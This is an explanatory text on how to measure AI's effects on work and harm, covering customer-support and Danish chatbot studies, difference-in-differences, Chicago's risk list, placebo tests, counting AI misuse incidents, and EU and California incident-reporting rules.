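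The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly and had slightly less satisfied customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, likewise suggests that AI can disrupt the best agents' way of working. The average gain of 15% is therefore a poor forecast of the gain at a company that employs mostly experts.

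### When the AI suddenly stops working

The customer-support assistant sometimes failed. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The outage is a useful natural experiment because customers kept writing in, so agents couldn't easily postpone their work until the AI came back.

When the assistant was down, agents who had used it still finished chats about 15–25% faster than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months improved more than those who had used it for one month, which suggests the agents had learned from it.

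But with the assistant working, chats were only 10–15% faster. The larger speedup during outages is more likely due to outages being rare and the chats during them being unusual than to agents working better without the AI. Only agents who had followed the AI's advice closely from the start got faster during outages, and since they chose to follow it, they may have been quicker learners anyway.

Outages also can't show how agents would have performed if they had never had the assistant, because using an AI can change what people can do without it.

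### Comparing changes

When access to an AI isn't random, researchers often compare how much two groups changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, a company might give an AI to its northern office but not its southern one, and count the reports each finishes per week.

| Office | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (gets the AI) | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| South (no AI) | 40 | 46 | +6 |

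estimated effect = (60 − 50) − (46 − 40) = 4 reports

The northern office was already ahead, which doesn't matter as long as both offices would have improved by the same amount without the AI. But the company then finds the previous year's figures.

| Office | Year 1, no AI | Year 2, no AI | Year 3, north has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| South | 34 | 40 | 46 |

The north had also improved by 4 more reports than the south between years 1 and 2, when neither office had the AI. If that pattern would have continued without the AI, the AI had no effect. Researchers couldn't have seen this from the four original numbers, so they need data from several earlier periods.

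Even with parallel trends, the estimated effect can depend on how we measure change. If the offices would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number of reports, the north would have reached 57.5 reports without the AI (15% growth, as in the south). The effect in the first table would then be 2.5 reports instead of 4.

Something else may also change when the AI is introduced. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2014 as part of wider bail reforms. Judges then relied less on money bail and released more people, with no sign of more missed court dates or new charges. But MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most of the change in release conditions happened before staff had completed the score, so the score itself could have had only a small effect on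 judges' decisions.

### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared trends for a whole labour market. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including software development, teaching and accountancy. They used official records of each worker's monthly pay and hours before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

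Chatbot users earned 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it didn't. The entire gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, users' pay grew no faster than expected from earlier trends, and the 95% interval rules out an average effect above 2%. There was no detectable effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

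The users' pay had already been growing slightly faster, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted that trend, as in the office example. This assumes the trend would have continued unchanged, but they can still rule out effects above 3% without the subtraction.

The study can't directly measure effects that reach users and non-users equally. If chatbots lowered everyone's pay in an occupation by 3%, the difference between the two groups would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this shared effect the "missing intercept". They looked for signs of it and found none. For example, the 11 occupations' share of all pay and hours in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

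Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other employed workers. Chatbots may not have caused either difference. People may have started using them because they had a new job to learn, and the earnings comparison is with other employed workers, not with non-users who also changed occupation.

The data end in December 2024, before most people had AI agents that could do long tasks by themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that two years of chatbots hardly changed Danish workers' pay, but much weaker evidence about AI's effect on their pay now.

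### Why large gains at a task can nearly disappear

The Danish result is compatible with the customer-support study, because a gain on one task leads to a smaller gain in pay. Here is an invented example.

| Step | Remaining gain |
|---|---|
| AI saves 30% of the time on suitable tasks | 30% |
| Those tasks take up a fifth of the user's week | 6% |
| Half of the saved time goes into useful extra work | 3% |
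| Half of the firm's staff use the AI | 1.5% for the firm |

If users receive a third of the value of their extra work, their pay rises by 1%, too little for the Danish study to detect. If firms like this make up a third of the economy, total output rises by about 0.5%.

Customer-support agents are unusual because the AI helped with most of their job. In Danish workplaces, 28% of workers used chatbots daily where employers provided a chatbot policy, tools and training, compared with 7% where employers provided none of these.

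AI can also create work for people other than the user. One in ten Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from checking and responding to students' use of it. A study of how much time the students saved would not count this extra work.

Some benefits may appear late because firms have to train staff and reorganise work before they get much from a new technology, and they pay for this straight away. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* made this point about national statistics in 2024. Delay is a reasonable explanation for small early effects, but people could also use it to excuse disappointing results indefinitely, so anyone who relies on it should say when they expect the gains to appear.

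### Chicago's list of people at risk

Harm is harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign criminals to use AI. The nearest example from policing is a list of 426 people that Chicago's police made in March 2013. A statistical model estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from how often they had been arrested with people who were later killed. The police were supposed to use the list to prevent shootings.

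Random selection for the Chicago list was refused, so *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) used two other comparisons. The first was with the city's earlier homicide trend. From April 2013, Chicago had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month than expected from that trend, a statistically significant fall.

The researchers then pretended that the list had started in other months. A false start in February 2013, before the list existed, gave an even bigger fall of 6.3. Homicides had started to fall before the police could have used the list. This kind of check, called a *placebo test*, takes almost no effort to run.

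The second comparison was with people who had similar arrest records and risk scores but weren't on the list. Saunders and colleagues estimated each person's chance p of being listed and gave each unlisted person a weight of p ÷ (1 − p). Someone with a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a person, and someone with an 80% chance counted as four. The weighting made the comparison group more like the people on the list, at least on the characteristics in the records. But headquarters had also used its own intelligence to choose names, and the weights couldn't adjust for that.

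People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. The homicide result is inconclusive because only three listed people were killed in the following year, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a 70% reduction in risk to nearly four times the risk.

They were, however, 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 6.7). The estimate is based on nine arrests, against five in the matched group, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for testing five outcomes. The police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so even a real increase in arrests wouldn't necessarily mean that listed people shot more often.

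The pilot was also a weak test of what such a list could do. Commanders got little guidance, and more than two-thirds of the police management presentations the researchers watched didn't mention the list.

### Counting harmful uses of AI

Counts of AI incidents have the same problem as Chicago's arrests, because they depend on how hard people look:

recorded incidents = attacks × share detected × share of those reported

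As in the earlier burglary example, the count can rise while the true number falls, for instance because a new law makes companies report more attacks. If a better tool raises the share of attacks detected from 10% to 20%, the count doubles even if the number of attacks stays the same. A real increase can also go uncounted if attackers get better at hiding their use of AI.

Developers' usage logs show what people asked for, including attempts that failed, which no victim would report. But they rarely show what happened next, and they don't cover people who use another company's model or run one on their own computer. The number of accounts a developer bans for misuse also rises whenever its detection improves.

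One remedy is to have reviewers check a random sample of conversations every month, using the same rules each time. But serious misuse is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at serious harm, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers could find more cases by checking a larger share of the conversations that an automated filter flags, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They would still need a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate what the filter misses.

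Developers' reports on individual cases of misuse can show how an attacker used AI and which safeguards failed. They can't show how common such attacks are, since developers choose which cases to publish. They also usually can't show that the attack would have failed without AI.

### Building a comparison for harm

Researchers can compare crimes that AI makes easier with crimes that it doesn't. Suppose a bank has the following records from before and after a capable AI model came out.

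| Recorded frauds | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | 200 | 320 | 1.6 |
| Bank cards stolen from the post | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |

Dividing 1.6 by 1.3 gives 1.23, so the count of scam emails is 23% higher than if it had risen in proportion to stolen cards. Division works better than subtraction here because better reporting multiplies both counts. If victims of each crime became 30% more likely to tell the bank, that would explain the whole rise in stolen cards and cancel out of the comparison.

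The bank still has to check that the two counts moved together in earlier years. It should also decide which frauds belong in each row before looking at the data. If thieves switch from stealing cards to sending scam emails, the ratio will overstate the total increase in crime. Because AI also improves email filters, the 23% would be the net effect of AI on attackers and defenders.

Researchers could also study what happens when users lose access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government chose the dates, so users' workloads didn't determine when they lost access.

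Researchers could compare software projects that had relied on these models with projects that used other companies' AI, before, during and after the 19 days when the models were unavailable. The main difficulty is that few users could have come to depend on the models, which were apparently Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched those only three days before the 19 days began. It may be more useful to measure what changed after the models returned on 1 July, using the earlier weeks as the baseline.

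Most users could also switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, so the comparison would measure only what these two models added.

Nineteen days is a very short time in which to measure an effect on crime. A country that normally records 100 relevant attacks a month would record about 63 in that time, and chance alone could easily move the count by 16 in either direction, so a fall smaller than about a quarter would be hard to detect. Many attacks also take weeks to plan or discover, so researchers would need the date each attack began.

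### What developers have to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to report harm, which is different from measuring how much of it AI caused. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report:

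- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code also calls for developers to keep gathering evidence after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

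Developers ask for some of the same evidence in their own frameworks. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists usage monitoring as a possible safeguard against misuse.

Fast reports help regulators respond to an incident, and they can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had tested for. To find out whether AI is increasing the number of attacks, regulators would also need counts of similar attacks that didn't involve AI. Developers could make their own figures much more useful by publishing how many conversations they checked and the date of every change to their detection rules.
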